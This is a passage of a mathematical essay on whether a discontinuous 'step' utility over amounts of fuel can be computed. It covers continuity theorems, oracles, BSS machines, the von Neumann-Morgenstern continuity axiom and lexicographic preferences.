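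Brattka (2016), in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*, lists finding the limits of bounded rising sequences as exactly as hard as finding limits in general. Finding a cluster point of a bounded sequence that may not converge is harder still. Every bounded sequence has at least one cluster point, a number that its terms approach as closely as you like infinitely often. But Brattka reports a 2008 result by Le Roux and Ziegler that some computable bounded sequences have no limit-computable cluster point, which means that no program can make guesses that converge to any of the sequence's cluster points.

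### The weakest discontinuous problem

Computing the step utility is exactly as hard as doing one equality test. A device that computes the step utility can test whether y is 0 when given the amount 1 − |y|, where |y| is the absolute value of y. This amount is 1 if y is 0 and less than 1 otherwise. Conversely, an equality test can compute the step utility by checking whether the smaller of the amount and 1 equals 1.

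In 2018 Matthias Schröder asked whether there is a weakest discontinuous problem, meaning one that is no harder than any other discontinuous problem. Brattka (2020) proposed a candidate in *The Discontinuity Problem*. The input describes a procedure and the data on which it runs, and the task is to output any endless sequence other than the one the procedure would produce. If the procedure doesn't produce a complete sequence, every answer is correct. For any program meant to solve this problem, there is an input that describes the program running on that same input. The program's output is then the one sequence it was supposed to avoid. The argument resembles the one in which the Contrarian does the opposite of what the Decider predicts.

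One equality test is enough to solve this problem. The program tests whether a search for a nonzero term in the procedure's output would ever succeed. If it would, the program outputs only zeros; otherwise it outputs only ones.

Brattka uses a game to show when this problem is the weakest. One player writes out an input piece by piece, and the other writes out an answer, waiting for more of the input whenever they like. The answering player has a winning strategy exactly when the problem is continuous. For the step utility, the input player can win by writing 1, 1, 1 and so on until the answering player gives an estimate within 1/4 of 0 or 1. If the estimate is near 0, the input player continues with ones. If it is near 1, the input player switches to a number just below 1. If the answering player waits forever, they lose because they never complete an answer.

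Brattka calls a problem effectively discontinuous if the input player has a winning strategy, and proves that these are exactly the problems at least as hard as the candidate. In this comparison, the steps before and after using the device must be continuous but need not be computable. If one of the two players always has a winning strategy, the candidate is therefore the weakest discontinuous problem.

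Whether the candidate is the weakest discontinuous problem depends on the axioms of set theory. It is the weakest under the axiom of determinacy, which guarantees a winning strategy for one player in a broad class of endless games. But that axiom contradicts the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept. Brattka uses the axiom of choice to construct a discontinuous problem for which neither player has a winning strategy, so the candidate is not the weakest. Any such problem must be complicated, because even with the axiom of choice, one player has a winning strategy whenever the set of possible inputs and the set of pairs of inputs and correct answers are both Borel sets, which can be built from simple sets in a countable number of steps.

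These difficulties arise only for problems that allow several correct answers. A utility function gives each outcome exactly one number, and Brattka cites a result that every discontinuous function of this kind is at least as hard as the equality test. The result therefore covers any discontinuous utility function of a real quantity, again if the steps around the device need only be continuous.

The result can fail if programs have to carry out those steps. Brattka's example is a function defined only at 0 and at the numbers 2^-n for n in A, where A is an infinite set and no program can list infinitely many of its members. The function is 1 at 0 and 0 at its other inputs. It is discontinuous, so no program can compute it. But no program can find, for every candidate for computing the function, an input on which that candidate fails.

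### The function whose limits are known

Leong's function approaches p as x approaches 1 from either side, but equals p + 1 at x = 1. A programmer who knows p can write both values into the program, so the program doesn't need to calculate a limit. But it must still test whether x equals 1, as Kennaway pointed out. If the function equals p everywhere else, computing it is exactly as hard as that test.

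Even a continuous utility function can be uncomputable if it depends on the limit of a sequence. The driver's utility function is computable if utility equals the number of litres of fuel up to 1 litre and stays at 1 after that. If it instead levels off at L litres, where L is the limit of the Specker sequence, the function is still continuous. But its value at 1 litre is L, which no program can compute, so no program can compute the function either.

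## The theorem that computable functions are continuous, and its assumptions

Lopez's fourth premise, that every computable function of real numbers is continuous, is a theorem. Braverman, in *On the Complexity of Real Functions*, traces the modern definition of a computable real function to work by Grzegorczyk and Lacombe in 1955, and the theorem follows from that definition in a few lines. The proof generalizes the argument about the step utility at 1 litre. It makes several assumptions about what the program receives and must output, and some of them may not hold for a real agent.

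### The proof

Suppose a program computes a function f, and let x be any input. We need to show that f(y) stays within any chosen error of f(x) when y is close enough to x.

Suppose we give the program a name of x that is twice as accurate as it has to be, so that the ith member is within 2^-(i+1) of x. For any whole number n, the program must eventually output the nth member of a name of f(x), a fraction q within 2^-n of f(x). By then it has read only finitely many members of its input, say the first k.

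Let y be any number within 2^-(k+1) of x. For each i up to k, the ith member is within 2^-(i+1) + 2^-(k+1) of y, which is at most 2^-i, so the same k members also begin a name of y. Given that name, the program goes through the same steps and outputs the same q, so q is also within 2^-n of f(y). Therefore f(x) and f(y) differ by at most 2 × 2^-n. Since n can be as large as we like, f is continuous at x.

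The proof needs the extra accuracy. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on is a name of 1, but its members are as far below 1 as the definition allows. No number above 1 has a name that begins with 1/2, so a program could conclude from the first member alone that the amount is at most 1. The proof works because the program must also give the right answer for less informative names, such as 1, 1, 1 and so on.

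For the step utility, with x = 1 and n = 2, every amount within 2^-(k+1) of 1 litre would need a utility within 1/2 of 1, but amounts just below 1 litre have utility 0. Choosing a different value at the threshold doesn't help. If exactly 1 litre had utility 1/2, then taking n = 3 would require all nearby amounts to have utilities between 1/4 and 3/4, but those below 1 litre have utility 0 and those above have utility 1.

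A program can still give a rough answer by always outputting 1/2, which is wrong by at most 1/2. No program can guarantee a smaller error, because it must give the same estimate for 1 litre and for some amount just below it, and no number is less than 1/2 away from both 1 and 0. In general, the smallest error a program can guarantee near a jump is half the jump's height. An agent whose utility jumps by 0.001 could therefore replace the jump with a steep slope and be wrong by at most about 0.0005.

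The theorem also implies that no computable function can sort all the real numbers into two nonempty groups. A continuous function on the real line cannot go from 0 to 1 without taking the values in between, so a function whose only values are 0 and 1 is computable only if it is constant. *Real Computation with Least Discrete Advice* (2008) attributes this to a lack of information about the input rather than to the limits of Turing machines.

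For any computable function on a closed interval such as [0, 1], a program can also calculate how close two inputs must be for their outputs to agree to a given accuracy, and the same distance works across the whole interval. This is a stronger property than continuity alone. Braverman's example is squaring a number between 0 and 1. To get the square to within 2^-n, a program reads member n + 1 of the name and squares it.

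### Programs with oracles

The converse of the theorem is false. The utility function that levels off at L, the limit of the Specker sequence, is continuous but uncomputable, and so is the constant function L. But giving the program more power shows that these functions are uncomputable for a different reason from the step utility.

An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for the answers to a fixed list of questions about whole numbers, such as whether machine 17 halts. Every function from whole numbers to whole numbers is computable with some oracle, because the oracle can hold a table of the function's values. However, *A generalization of Markov's approach to the continuity problem* (Rauzy, 2023) states that a function on the real numbers is computable with some oracle if and only if it is continuous.

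One direction follows from the proof above, which still works if the program has an oracle. By the time the program outputs q, it has read only k members of its input. On the name of y that begins with the same members, it makes the same oracle queries and gets the same answers, so it again outputs q. Ziegler's *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* describes such arguments as purely information-theoretic.

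For the other direction, suppose f is continuous. We can number all pairs of intervals whose endpoints are fractions, so an oracle can store, for each pair, whether f sends every point of the first interval into the second. To find f(x) to within 0.01, a program uses the name of x to produce ever narrower intervals around x, pairs them with intervals of width 0.01, and checks the pairs one after another. Because f is continuous, the program eventually finds a pair for which f sends the first interval into the second. Any fraction in the second interval is then within 0.01 of f(x).

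An oracle for the halting problem therefore makes the constant function L computable, but no oracle makes the step utility computable. If an agent can learn about amounts only through names, a more powerful computer will not help it compute the step utility, even one that nobody could build.

Ziegler also considers nondeterministic machines, which make guesses and count as successful if some sequence of guesses leads to a valid result. These can compute step functions, but a real machine has to follow one sequence of guesses, and it may be the wrong one.

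### Inputs that are programs

The proof assumes that the program reads its input piece by piece. An agent might instead receive the code of a program that generates the amount. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014) point out in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* that such code determines the number completely from the start, whereas a finite part of a name fits infinitely many numbers. The proof therefore doesn't apply to such an agent.

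The earlier proof from the halting problem still works for the step utility. It used the code of a number x that is 0 exactly when a machine M never halts. An amount of 1 − x litres has utility 1 exactly when x is 0, so a program that computed the step utility from codes would solve the halting problem.

Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved a general theorem of this kind in 1957, for functions whose inputs are infinite sequences of whole numbers. Tseitin (also spelled Ceitin) independently proved it in 1962 for a wider class of inputs that includes the real numbers. *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021) sets out both versions.

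For real numbers, the theorem requires a single program that takes the code of any computable real number and outputs a name of the function's value there. The function must have a value at every computable real number, and different codes for the same number must give the same value. Any such function is continuous at every computable real number. An algorithm can also convert the program for the function into one that calculates how close two inputs must be for their values to agree to a given accuracy.

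The halting problem is enough to prove the continuity part. Suppose some computable number x has fractions r arbitrarily close to it for which f(r) differs from f(x) by more than a fixed amount d. A program can find one within any given distance of x by trying all the nearby fractions until it confirms a large enough difference. For any machine M, we can write code that prints an extra-accurate name of x for as long as M runs. If M halts at step t, the code finds such an r within 2^-(t+1) of x and prints r from then on. The output is a name of x if M runs forever, and a name of r if M halts. Estimating f from this code and comparing the result with f(x) would therefore show whether M halts. No program can do this for every M, so there are no such fractions near x.

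There also cannot be a jump at x that appears only at computable numbers other than fractions. Suppose there were computable numbers y as close to x as we like with f(y) more than d away from f(x). The first part of the proof also applies at y, so some fraction very close to y has a value within d/2 of f(y), and therefore more than d/2 away from f(x). There would then be such fractions as close to x as we like, which the first part ruled out.

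Both parts use the fact that a program can list the fractions and find one near any number. The first part also assumes that f has a value at whatever number the code generates, and that f gives the same value for this unusual code for x as for any other.

The theorem establishes continuity only at computable inputs. *Effective Banach spaces* (2012) proves that some function satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, and so is continuous at every computable number, but can't be extended continuously to some of the numbers that no program can generate.

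This theorem, unlike the one for names, fails if programs have oracles. Rauzy's example is the function that is 1 at 0 and 0 at every other computable number. A program with an oracle for the halting problem can compute both this function and the step utility from codes.

Codes give a program slightly more information than names do. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that, in a wide range of settings, the only extra information a program can use is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program for the number. To see how this could help, suppose an amount is either 0 or 2^-n for some whole number n. Call n compressible if some program less than half as long as the binary form of n prints n. We want to confirm that the amount is either 0 or 2^-n for a compressible n.

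Suppose the code is 1,000 binary digits long. The program runs the code until it finds n or rules out every n of up to 3,000 binary digits, which takes an enormous but finite time. If it finds n, it can search for a short program that prints n. If it rules out all those numbers, the amount is either 0 or 2^-n for some longer n. In the second case, the code plus a few fixed instructions is a program that prints n, and it is less than half as long as n. The property holds in both cases, so the program can confirm it without finding out whether the amount is 0. A program that reads only names can't confirm the property for 0, because most large numbers are not compressible, so some amounts arbitrarily close to 0 lack the property.

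Friedberg discovered in 1958 that some properties are semi-decidable from codes but not from names. This does not provide a way to compute the step utility, because by Tseitin's theorem programs can compute the same functions on the computable real numbers from codes as from names.

### Functions with no value at the jump

The theorem implies continuity only at inputs where the function has a value. For example, the sign of x is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. If 0 is not a possible input, a program can compute the sign, since it can always determine the order of two numbers that are guaranteed to differ. This function is continuous because the sign stays the same in a small region around each input. The program would run forever on the input 0, but it still computes the function. Neumann and Pauly (2016) explain in *A topological view on algebraic computation models* that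 the definition places no constraint on what a program does with inputs outside the function's domain.

The step utility is likewise computable if the amount is never exactly 1 litre. The program may still take arbitrarily long, since the amount can be arbitrarily close to 1 litre, but long waits may be rare. Suppose the amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2 litres. The program can stop by the twentieth member unless the amount is within 2 × 2^-20 of 1 litre, and the chance of that is about 1 in 500,000. The chance of exactly 1 litre is zero, so an agent with the step utility would almost never get stuck, unless something in its environment made exact amounts likely, such as another agent that deliberately offered it exactly 1 litre.

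The definition also requires one program to work for all inputs. *Computability in Harmonic Analysis* (2020) notes that for each x, including 0, some program correctly outputs the sign. For the step utility, two programs are enough, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. To choose between them, an agent would still need to know whether the amount is below 1 litre.

Finally, the proof assumes that the output depends on the number and not on its name. Without this assumption, a program that outputs q on one name of y could output something else on another. The theorem doesn't apply to the tolerant tests described earlier because their output can depend on the name. They can switch abruptly between outputs because both are correct near the threshold.

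### Inputs with more or less information

Di Gianantonio explains in *Real Number Computability and Domain Theory* that programs can translate between many of the usual notations for real numbers. The theorem therefore does not depend on which of these notations the program reads.

Leong's label gives the count of a number's digits, or −1 if they never end. It makes the step utility computable, provided nobody writes 1 as 0.999.... If the label is a count, the program reads that many digits and compares the amount with 1 exactly. If the label is −1, the amount is not 1, so the program can determine whether it is above or below 1 by reading enough digits.

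This is consistent with the theorem because the label changes which inputs begin the same way. The names of 1 and 0.999999 can agree for many members, but their labels differ from the start, because one has a single digit and the other has seven. Whoever wrote the label has already worked out whether the amount is exactly 1, so the program doesn't have to.

No program can add the label to an arbitrary name. However many members of the name 1, 1, 1, ... the program has read, the number might still be slightly below 1 and have more digits. An agent whose information about the fuel comes from ever finer measurements therefore cannot produce the label.

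Other notations can also supply the missing fact. Suppose the input is a table that shows, for every fraction, whether the amount is below it, which is a version of a Dedekind cut. A program can then compute the step utility by looking up the entry for 1. Di Gianantonio notes that Dedekind cuts are not equivalent to the usual notations.

Although these notations make particular thresholds easy to recognise, no notation lets a program decide equality for all real numbers. *Realistic models of computability on the real numbers* (Brattka, 2000) mentions a counting proof. Suppose a program could decide equality in some notation. If it received two copies of the same written number, it would answer "equal" after reading a finite part of each. It would give the same answer if the second input were any other written number with the same beginning, so every written number with that beginning must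 represent the same real number. Each real number would then have a finite string of symbols that identifies it. This is impossible, because there are only as many finite strings as whole numbers, and there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

Letting a program revise its output is one way to avoid the theorem. As the discussion of limits showed, such a guessing program can compute the step utility if it reads ordinary names. But Ziegler reports a result by Brattka and Hertling, which surprised people in the field, that every function computable in this way is continuous if the input is also just a sequence of fractions that converges to the amount at an unknown rate.

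For the step utility, the proof starts with the input sequence 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ... The program's guesses must converge to 0, so it eventually outputs a guess below 1/3. The input then switches to repeating 3/4, which also has utility 0, so the program must later output another guess below 1/3. The input then moves to 7/8, and so on. The whole input converges to 1, which has utility 1, but the program's guesses fall below 1/3 infinitely often, so they do not converge to 1. Ziegler extends the result to inputs and outputs that are limits of limits.

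One-sided approximations allow some jumps. Suppose the program receives upper bounds that fall towards the amount, and only has to output upper bounds that fall towards the utility. It can output 1, and switch to 0 once a bound drops below 1 litre. Ziegler gives a mirror image of this example, using lower bounds. But such programs can compute only functions that never decrease, and an agent with an upper bound of 1 on its utility does not know whether the bound will later fall to 0.

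### Machines that compare real numbers exactly

In 1989 Blum, Shub and Smale described a machine, now known as the BSS model, that can store an entire real number in one memory cell. Its basic steps are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and exact comparison, and its program may contain a finite number of real constants. A BSS machine computes the step utility by comparing the amount with 1 and outputting 1 or 0. Lopez's fourth premise is therefore false if "computable" means computable by a BSS machine.

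The model has practical advantages. *Kolmogorov Complexity Theory over the Reals* (2008) describes it as an idealisation of the floating-point arithmetic in ordinary computers, and notes that an equivalent model is popular in computational geometry. *Numerical Algorithmic Science and Engineering within Computer Science* (2019) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Traub, who argued that physicists should prefer a model with exact arithmetic and comparisons because it is more useful for scientific computing. Brattka acknowledges that languages such as Java and C let programmers write comparisons between real variables as if they were exact.

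Brattka's main objection is that no physical computer can carry out the comparisons. This does little harm if the problem is continuous. For example, the standard method for square roots includes a discontinuous test but works well in practice. The results can be much worse if the problem is discontinuous. Brattka gives the example of a function that is 1 if x is a fraction, and 0 if x is not a fraction but x^2 is. A BSS machine can compare x^2 with every fraction in turn until it finds a match, then check whether the square root of that fraction is also a fraction. The function is 0 at √2 and 1 at 1.41421356, and no approximation to the input can determine its value.

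The model also excludes functions that ordinary computers handle easily. A BSS-computable function is one polynomial divided by another on each piece of its domain, so the square root and e^x are not computable. Braverman and Cook, in *Computing over the Reals*, object that the model's negative results therefore do not correspond to computing practice. The square root could be added as a basic step, but Neumann and Pauly point out that the class of computable functions changes with the choice of basic steps, and that even including division makes a difference.

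The constants cause another difficulty, because they can let a BSS machine solve the halting problem. The binary digits of L show which Turing machines halt, and a machine with L as a constant can read off these digits by repeatedly doubling the number, comparing it with 1, and subtracting 1 whenever the result is at least 1. Braverman therefore allows only computable constants, and *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) adopts this restriction.

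Neumann and Pauly use Weihrauch reducibility, the method of comparing uncomputable tasks described earlier, to measure how much exact comparison adds. They show that BSS machines are at most as powerful as ordinary programs allowed a single use of a device that finds the limit of a convergent sequence of whole numbers. So exact comparisons would let an agent compute the step utility, but would not give it a general method for finding the limits of sequences of real numbers.

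Brattka and Hertling designed a machine that keeps the convenience of the BSS model but replaces exact comparison with a tolerant test, whose margin the programmer chooses. With suitable limits on running time, this machine computes the same functions as Turing machines that read names, and a Turing machine takes little more than the square of the tolerant machine's running time. The tolerant machine cannot compute the step utility.

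### Braverman's alternative definition

Braverman considers it a drawback that the standard definition excludes even the simplest step function. People would expect a function that involves only 0, 1 and a comparison to be computable in some sense, and step functions naturally describe some physical systems, such as quantum energy levels. The standard definition also classifies as uncomputable both functions that are difficult in some deep way and functions that merely have a jump at a single point.

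Braverman instead calls a function computable if a program can draw its graph. The program receives the exact centre and size of a pixel. It must colour the pixel black if the graph passes through it, and white if the graph stays out of a pixel twice as wide with the same centre. Otherwise, either colour is acceptable. For continuous functions on a closed and bounded interval with computable endpoints, this definition agrees with the standard one.

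From 0 to 2 litres, the graph of the step utility is two horizontal line segments, at heights 0 and 1. A program can calculate how far a pixel is from each segment, so the step utility is computable in Braverman's sense. The table below compares the three definitions for functions restricted to a bounded range of inputs.

| Function | Computable from names | Computable by a BSS machine with any constants | Has a graph that a program can draw |
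|---|---|---|---|
| Step utility | No | Yes | Yes |
| e^x | Yes | No | Yes |
| The constant L | No | Yes | No |

The definition has to exclude some functions to be useful. Braverman mentions functions from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself whose graphs come arbitrarily close to every point of a square. A program can draw such a graph by colouring the whole square black, which gives no information about the function's values. Braverman suggests, as one solution, considering only functions that approach finitely many values near each point. The step utility meets this condition because it approaches only 0 and 1 near 1 litre.

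But from a picture of the graph, an agent that has exactly 1 litre would learn only that its utility is 0 or 1. Braverman shows that adding the points at the edge of a bounded set makes no difference to whether a program can draw it. The segment at height 0 comes arbitrarily close to 1 litre and the segment at height 1 begins there, so the picture shows both 0 and 1 at the threshold. The same picture would be correct if exactly 1 litre had utility 0. The agent could still use the picture to find the utility of any other amount.

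## Classical theorems on preferences and three meanings of continuity

A computable function of real numbers must be continuous, but Achmiz's original objection was about the continuity axiom, which is a condition on preferences. People use the word "continuity" for three different conditions in this debate:

- The continuity axiom concerns mixing probabilities, and rules out lotteries that are infinitely better or worse than others.
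- A preference is continuous if small enough changes to the options never overturn it. If the agent prefers x to y, it also prefers everything close enough to x over y, and it prefers x over everything close enough to y.
- A utility function is continuous if it has no jumps.

The continuity axiom can be stated without defining what it means for two outcomes to be close. The other two conditions need such a definition, and an agent can satisfy the axiom while violating both.

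### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) states the theorem for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. Mixing two lotteries means tossing a biased coin and playing the first lottery if it lands heads and the second if it lands tails. The first lottery's weight is the probability of heads. The axioms are as follows.

1. Ordering: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive. (Achmiz counted these as two axioms, which is why he spoke of four.)
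2. Independence: if the agent prefers P to Q, it also prefers a mixture of P and R to a mixture of Q and R, for any lottery R, as long as R has the same weight in both mixtures and that weight is less than 1.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q, and some mixture of P and R is worse than Q. Both mixtures must give P and R weights above 0.

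An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any two such functions for the same agent differ only in their zero point and unit, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The continuity axiom allows a single number to measure each outcome. Suppose an outcome x lies between a better outcome b and a worse outcome w. By independence, a mixture of b and w improves as the weight on b rises, so there is a dividing point p such that mixtures with more than p on b are better than x and mixtures with less are worse. The mixture with weight p on b must be exactly as good as x. If it were better, then by continuity we could add a little more w and still have something better than x, even though the weight on b would now be less than p. If it were worse, we could add a little more b and reach a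 similar contradiction. If b has utility 1 and w has utility 0, the utility of x is p.

This argument doesn't use distances between outcomes, which could be pizzas or job offers. We therefore can't infer from the theorem whether the utility function is continuous, as Hosoya (2023) points out in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*.

### A discontinuous utility that satisfies the axioms

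A lottery's expected step utility is the chance of getting at least 1 litre of fuel. An agent that maximises this chance satisfies all the axioms. It can order any two lotteries by comparing their chances. Independence holds because mixing both lotteries with the same R shrinks the difference between their chances but doesn't reverse it.

For the continuity axiom, suppose P, Q and R give chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of getting at least 1 litre. A mixture with weight 3/4 on P and 1/4 on R gives a chance of 0.7, which is better than Q. Swapping the weights gives a chance of 0.3, which is worse than Q. Suitable weights exist for any three different chances, because the mixture's chance changes smoothly as the weights change.

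The agent's preference over amounts of fuel is still discontinuous. It prefers 1 litre to half a litre, but it regards every amount below 1 litre, even 0.999 litres, as no better than half a litre. No continuous utility function represents the same choices between lotteries, because any function that does can differ from the step utility only in its zero point and unit, so it has a jump in the same place.

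### When a jump can be removed

A utility function can jump even when the preference it represents does not. Suppose an agent always prefers more fuel to less. Its utility equals the number of litres if it has less than 1 litre, and the number of litres plus 1 if it has 1 litre or more. This function jumps from nearly 1 to 2 at 1 litre. But if the agent only chooses between sure amounts, we can subtract 1 from the upper part and get a continuous function that ranks the amounts in the same order.

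Fishburn presents a general theorem of this kind, using a result that Gérard Debreu proved in 1964. If a continuous preference has a utility function, it also has a continuous one. Hosoya describes Debreu's 1954 theorem, which guarantees that a utility function exists. It applies when the options form a connected space and some countable set of them comes arbitrarily close to every option, as the fractions do among amounts of fuel. On such a space, a complete and transitive preference is continuous exactly when a continuous utility function represents it.

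But sliding the upper part down changes the agent's choices between lotteries. Suppose the agent can have 1 litre for certain or a 60% chance of 2 litres. With the original function, the certain litre has utility 2 and the gamble has expected utility 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the agent takes the litre. With the continuous function, the values are 1 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it takes the gamble.

If the agent only ranks sure amounts, a program can confirm each of its strict preferences by comparing names, even though the original utility function is uncomputable. But if the agent must also compare an amount close to 1 litre with a 50% chance of 2 litres, which has expected utility 1.5, the program has to determine which side of the jump the amount is on.

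### A stronger condition on lotteries

To guarantee a continuous utility function, we need a condition that accounts for the distances between outcomes. A sequence of lotteries converges weakly to a lottery P if the expected value of every bounded continuous function of the outcome converges to its expected value under P. For example, the sure amounts 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 litres and so on converge weakly to a sure litre, because the values of any continuous function at these amounts converge to its value at 1.

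A preference is weakly continuous if P is at least as good as Q whenever one sequence of lotteries converges weakly to P, another converges weakly to Q, and each lottery in the first sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in the second.

The agent with the step utility fails this test. It prefers a fair coin toss for 2 litres or nothing to 0.9 litres, 0.99 litres, 0.999 litres and so on. Weak continuity would then require the toss to be at least as good as 1 litre, but the toss has expected utility 1/2 and the litre has utility 1.

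Hosoya uses a similar argument for any jump. Suppose there are outcomes arbitrarily close to x whose utilities all exceed that of x by at least some fixed amount. A mixture of x with a small enough chance of one of these outcomes is better than x by less than that amount. All of these outcomes are then better than the mixture, but x, their limit, is worse.

Weak continuity also forces the utility function to be bounded. Suppose utility equals the number of litres, with no upper limit, and consider a lottery that gives 2^n litres with probability 2^-n and otherwise nothing. Its expected utility is 1 for every n, so the agent considers it exactly as good as a sure litre. As n grows, these lotteries converge weakly to getting nothing for certain, because the large prize's contribution to the expectation of any bounded function tends to 0. Weak continuity would then require the agent to consider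 nothing at least as good as 1 litre, although it prefers the litre.

These two arguments give one direction of a theorem that Jean-Michel Grandmont proved in 1972. An agent maximises the expected value of a bounded, continuous utility function exactly when its preference satisfies ordering and independence and is weakly continuous. In Hosoya's account of the proof, Grandmont first used Debreu's theorem to get a continuous function on the lotteries. He then used independence to choose this function so that the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. Finally, he extended the function to a larger space, where a standard result shows that it must be the expected value of some bounded continuous function of the outcome.

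Requiring utility to be bounded is a serious restriction for economists, who often use the square root or the logarithm of wealth, both of which are unbounded. Hosoya avoids this restriction by requiring weak continuity only within limited ranges, which for amounts of fuel could be 0 to 1 litre, 0 to 2 litres and so on. The lotteries with ever larger prizes then no longer matter, because no single range contains all of them. For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, this condition and independence hold exactly when the agent maximises the expected value of a continuous utility function, bounded or not. The step utility still fails, because a single range contains 2 litres and all the amounts in the coin-toss example.

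Even Hosoya's weaker condition implies the continuity axiom, because slightly changing the weights of a mixture produces a lottery that is close to the original in the weak sense. The step utility shows that the converse is false. Lopez's two uses of "continuous" are therefore related, as Lopez suspected, but an argument for the axiom is not by itself an argument for a continuous utility function. Computable versions of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which the next section covers, assume a condition of the stronger type.

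### Lexicographic preferences and the continuity axiom

Achmiz's example of a preference with no utility function was a lexicographic preference. Suppose a driver choosing between two lotteries always takes the one with the higher chance of getting home, and compares the chances of a hot drink only if the chances of getting home are exactly equal. Write (1,0) for getting home without a drink, (0,1) for being stranded with a drink, and (0,0) for being stranded without one. The driver prefers (1,0) to (0,1), and (0,1) to (0,0).

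A mixture of the best outcome, (1,0), with weight t and the worst, (0,0), with weight 1 − t gives a chance t of getting home. The middle outcome, (0,1), gives no chance, so the mixture is better whenever t is greater than 0, however small. These preferences therefore violate the continuity axiom, which requires some mixture with positive weights to be worse than the middle outcome.

This preference satisfies the other two axioms. Ordering holds because the driver can compare any two pairs of chances. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks both differences between them in the same proportion, so the first nonzero difference still favours the same lottery.

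We can also show directly that the driver isn't maximising any expected utility. If the best outcome has utility 1, the worst 0, and the middle one some number m between them, then a mixture with weight m/2 on the best outcome and the rest on the worst has expected utility m/2. This is less than m, but the driver prefers the mixture to the middle outcome.

Fishburn gives a more dramatic example. Someone can either take $1 for certain or toss a new penny n times. If every toss lands heads, they are executed, and otherwise they receive $2. A person who would take the $1 for every value of n violates the continuity axiom. With 100 tosses, only one of more than 10^30 possible sequences leads to execution, and Fishburn thinks that many people would accept the gamble for some large enough n. He mentions that people often cite the willingness to cross the street or drive a car as evidence for the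 axiom. These examples concern how people choose, and the question of whether an agent ought to satisfy the axiom belongs with the philosophical arguments.

### Programs with lexicographic preferences

If the probabilities are fractions, a short program can always work out which lottery the driver prefers. Suppose lottery A gives a 2/6 chance of getting home and a 1/5 chance of a drink, and lottery B gives a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 1/4 chance of a drink. The program checks that 2 × 3 equals 6 × 1, so the chances of getting home are equal. It then compares the chances of a drink and chooses B. An agent that runs this program is computable but violates the continuity axiom.

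The result is different if the program receives the probabilities as names. Suppose lottery A gives a 1/2 chance of getting home and no chance of a drink, while lottery B gives a chance p of getting home and a 1/4 chance of a drink. The driver prefers B if p is at least 1/2 and A otherwise. A program that always found the preferred lottery would therefore compute a step function with its threshold at 1/2, which no program can do from names. The obvious program, which compares the chances of getting home until it finds a difference, runs forever when p is exactly 1/2.

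An agent that maximises expected utility can also get stuck when it reads names, but only when two lotteries have exactly equal expected utility. Either choice is then fine, so it can use a tolerant test and accept a tiny possible loss. The driver gets stuck in a case where one lottery is strictly better than the other. A tolerant test would sometimes ignore the drink and sometimes trade a small chance of getting home for it, which the driver would never accept. If the probabilities come from noisy measurements, exact ties are so rare that the driver will behave almost exactly like someone who doesn't care about drinks.

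Lopez guessed that computability would justify the continuity axiom, and in one setting it does. Suppose an agent chooses between lotteries over a fixed finite list of outcomes and reads their probabilities as names, and a program can confirm each of its strict preferences in finite time. Let the agent prefer P to Q and Q to R, and suppose the program is given names of P's probabilities that are twice as accurate as they need to be. The program confirms that P is better than Q after reading finitely many members of the names. If a mixture of P and R puts a small enough weight on R, the names of its probabilities can begin with the same members, so the program also confirms that the mixture is better than Q. In the same way, a mixture of R with a small enough weight on P is worse than Q, which gives both of the mixtures that the axiom requires.

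No program reading names can confirm the driver's preference for B when p is exactly 1/2, so the driver is not a counterexample to this argument. The guess is therefore right for agents that read probabilities as names and can confirm all their strict preferences, but wrong for agents that receive probabilities as fractions.

### Debreu's proof

The driver's choices don't maximise any expected utility. Some preferences can't even be represented by assigning numbers that put the options in the right order. Debreu proved in 1954 that the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers is an example. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) sets out the argument and extends it.

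An agent ranks pairs (a, b), where a is an amount of fuel and b is an amount of water. It prefers more fuel, and uses water only to break exact ties. Suppose a function u gives every pair a real number, with higher numbers for pairs the agent prefers.

1. For every amount of fuel a, the agent prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0). The numbers u(a, 0) and u(a, 1) are therefore the ends of an interval with positive length.
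2. If a is less than c, the agent prefers (c, 0) to (a, 1). The whole interval for a therefore lies below the whole interval for c, and the two do not overlap.
3. Every interval of positive length contains a fraction. Choosing one from each interval gives a different fraction for every real number a.
4. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers than fractions.

The proof doesn't assume that u is continuous or computable, so allowing discontinuous or uncomputable functions would not help. The obstacle is that the real line cannot contain uncountably many disjoint intervals of positive length.

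Banerjee shows that the same argument rules out a utility function for many other preferences that use one quantity to break ties in another. For example, an agent might rank pairs of numbers by their total, and among pairs with the same total prefer the more balanced one, so that (2, 2) beats (1, 3). Fishburn gives an example with only one quantity, in which the agent ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by absolute value and prefers the positive number when two have the same absolute value. The utilities of −r and r would then enclose a separate interval for every positive r, which is impossible for the same reason.

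Tie-breaking causes no difficulty if there are only countably many levels to separate. If fuel comes in whole litres and water in any amount, the utility a + b/(1 + b) works for a litres of fuel and b litres of water, because the water term is less than 1 and so can't make up for a missing litre of fuel.

Fishburn gives the exact condition for a complete and transitive preference to have a utility function. Options that the agent regards as equally good form a single level, and some countable set of levels must include a level between any two different levels outside the set. In the fuel and water example, only pairs with the same amount of fuel lie between (a, 0) and (a, 1), so the set would need at least one member for every real number a.

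We can also allow utilities that are not real numbers. Rizza uses number systems that lack the Archimedean property to obtain a large family of simple utility functions for the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. For example, the value of (a, b) could be a + bε, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive fraction.

### Pairs of rational numbers

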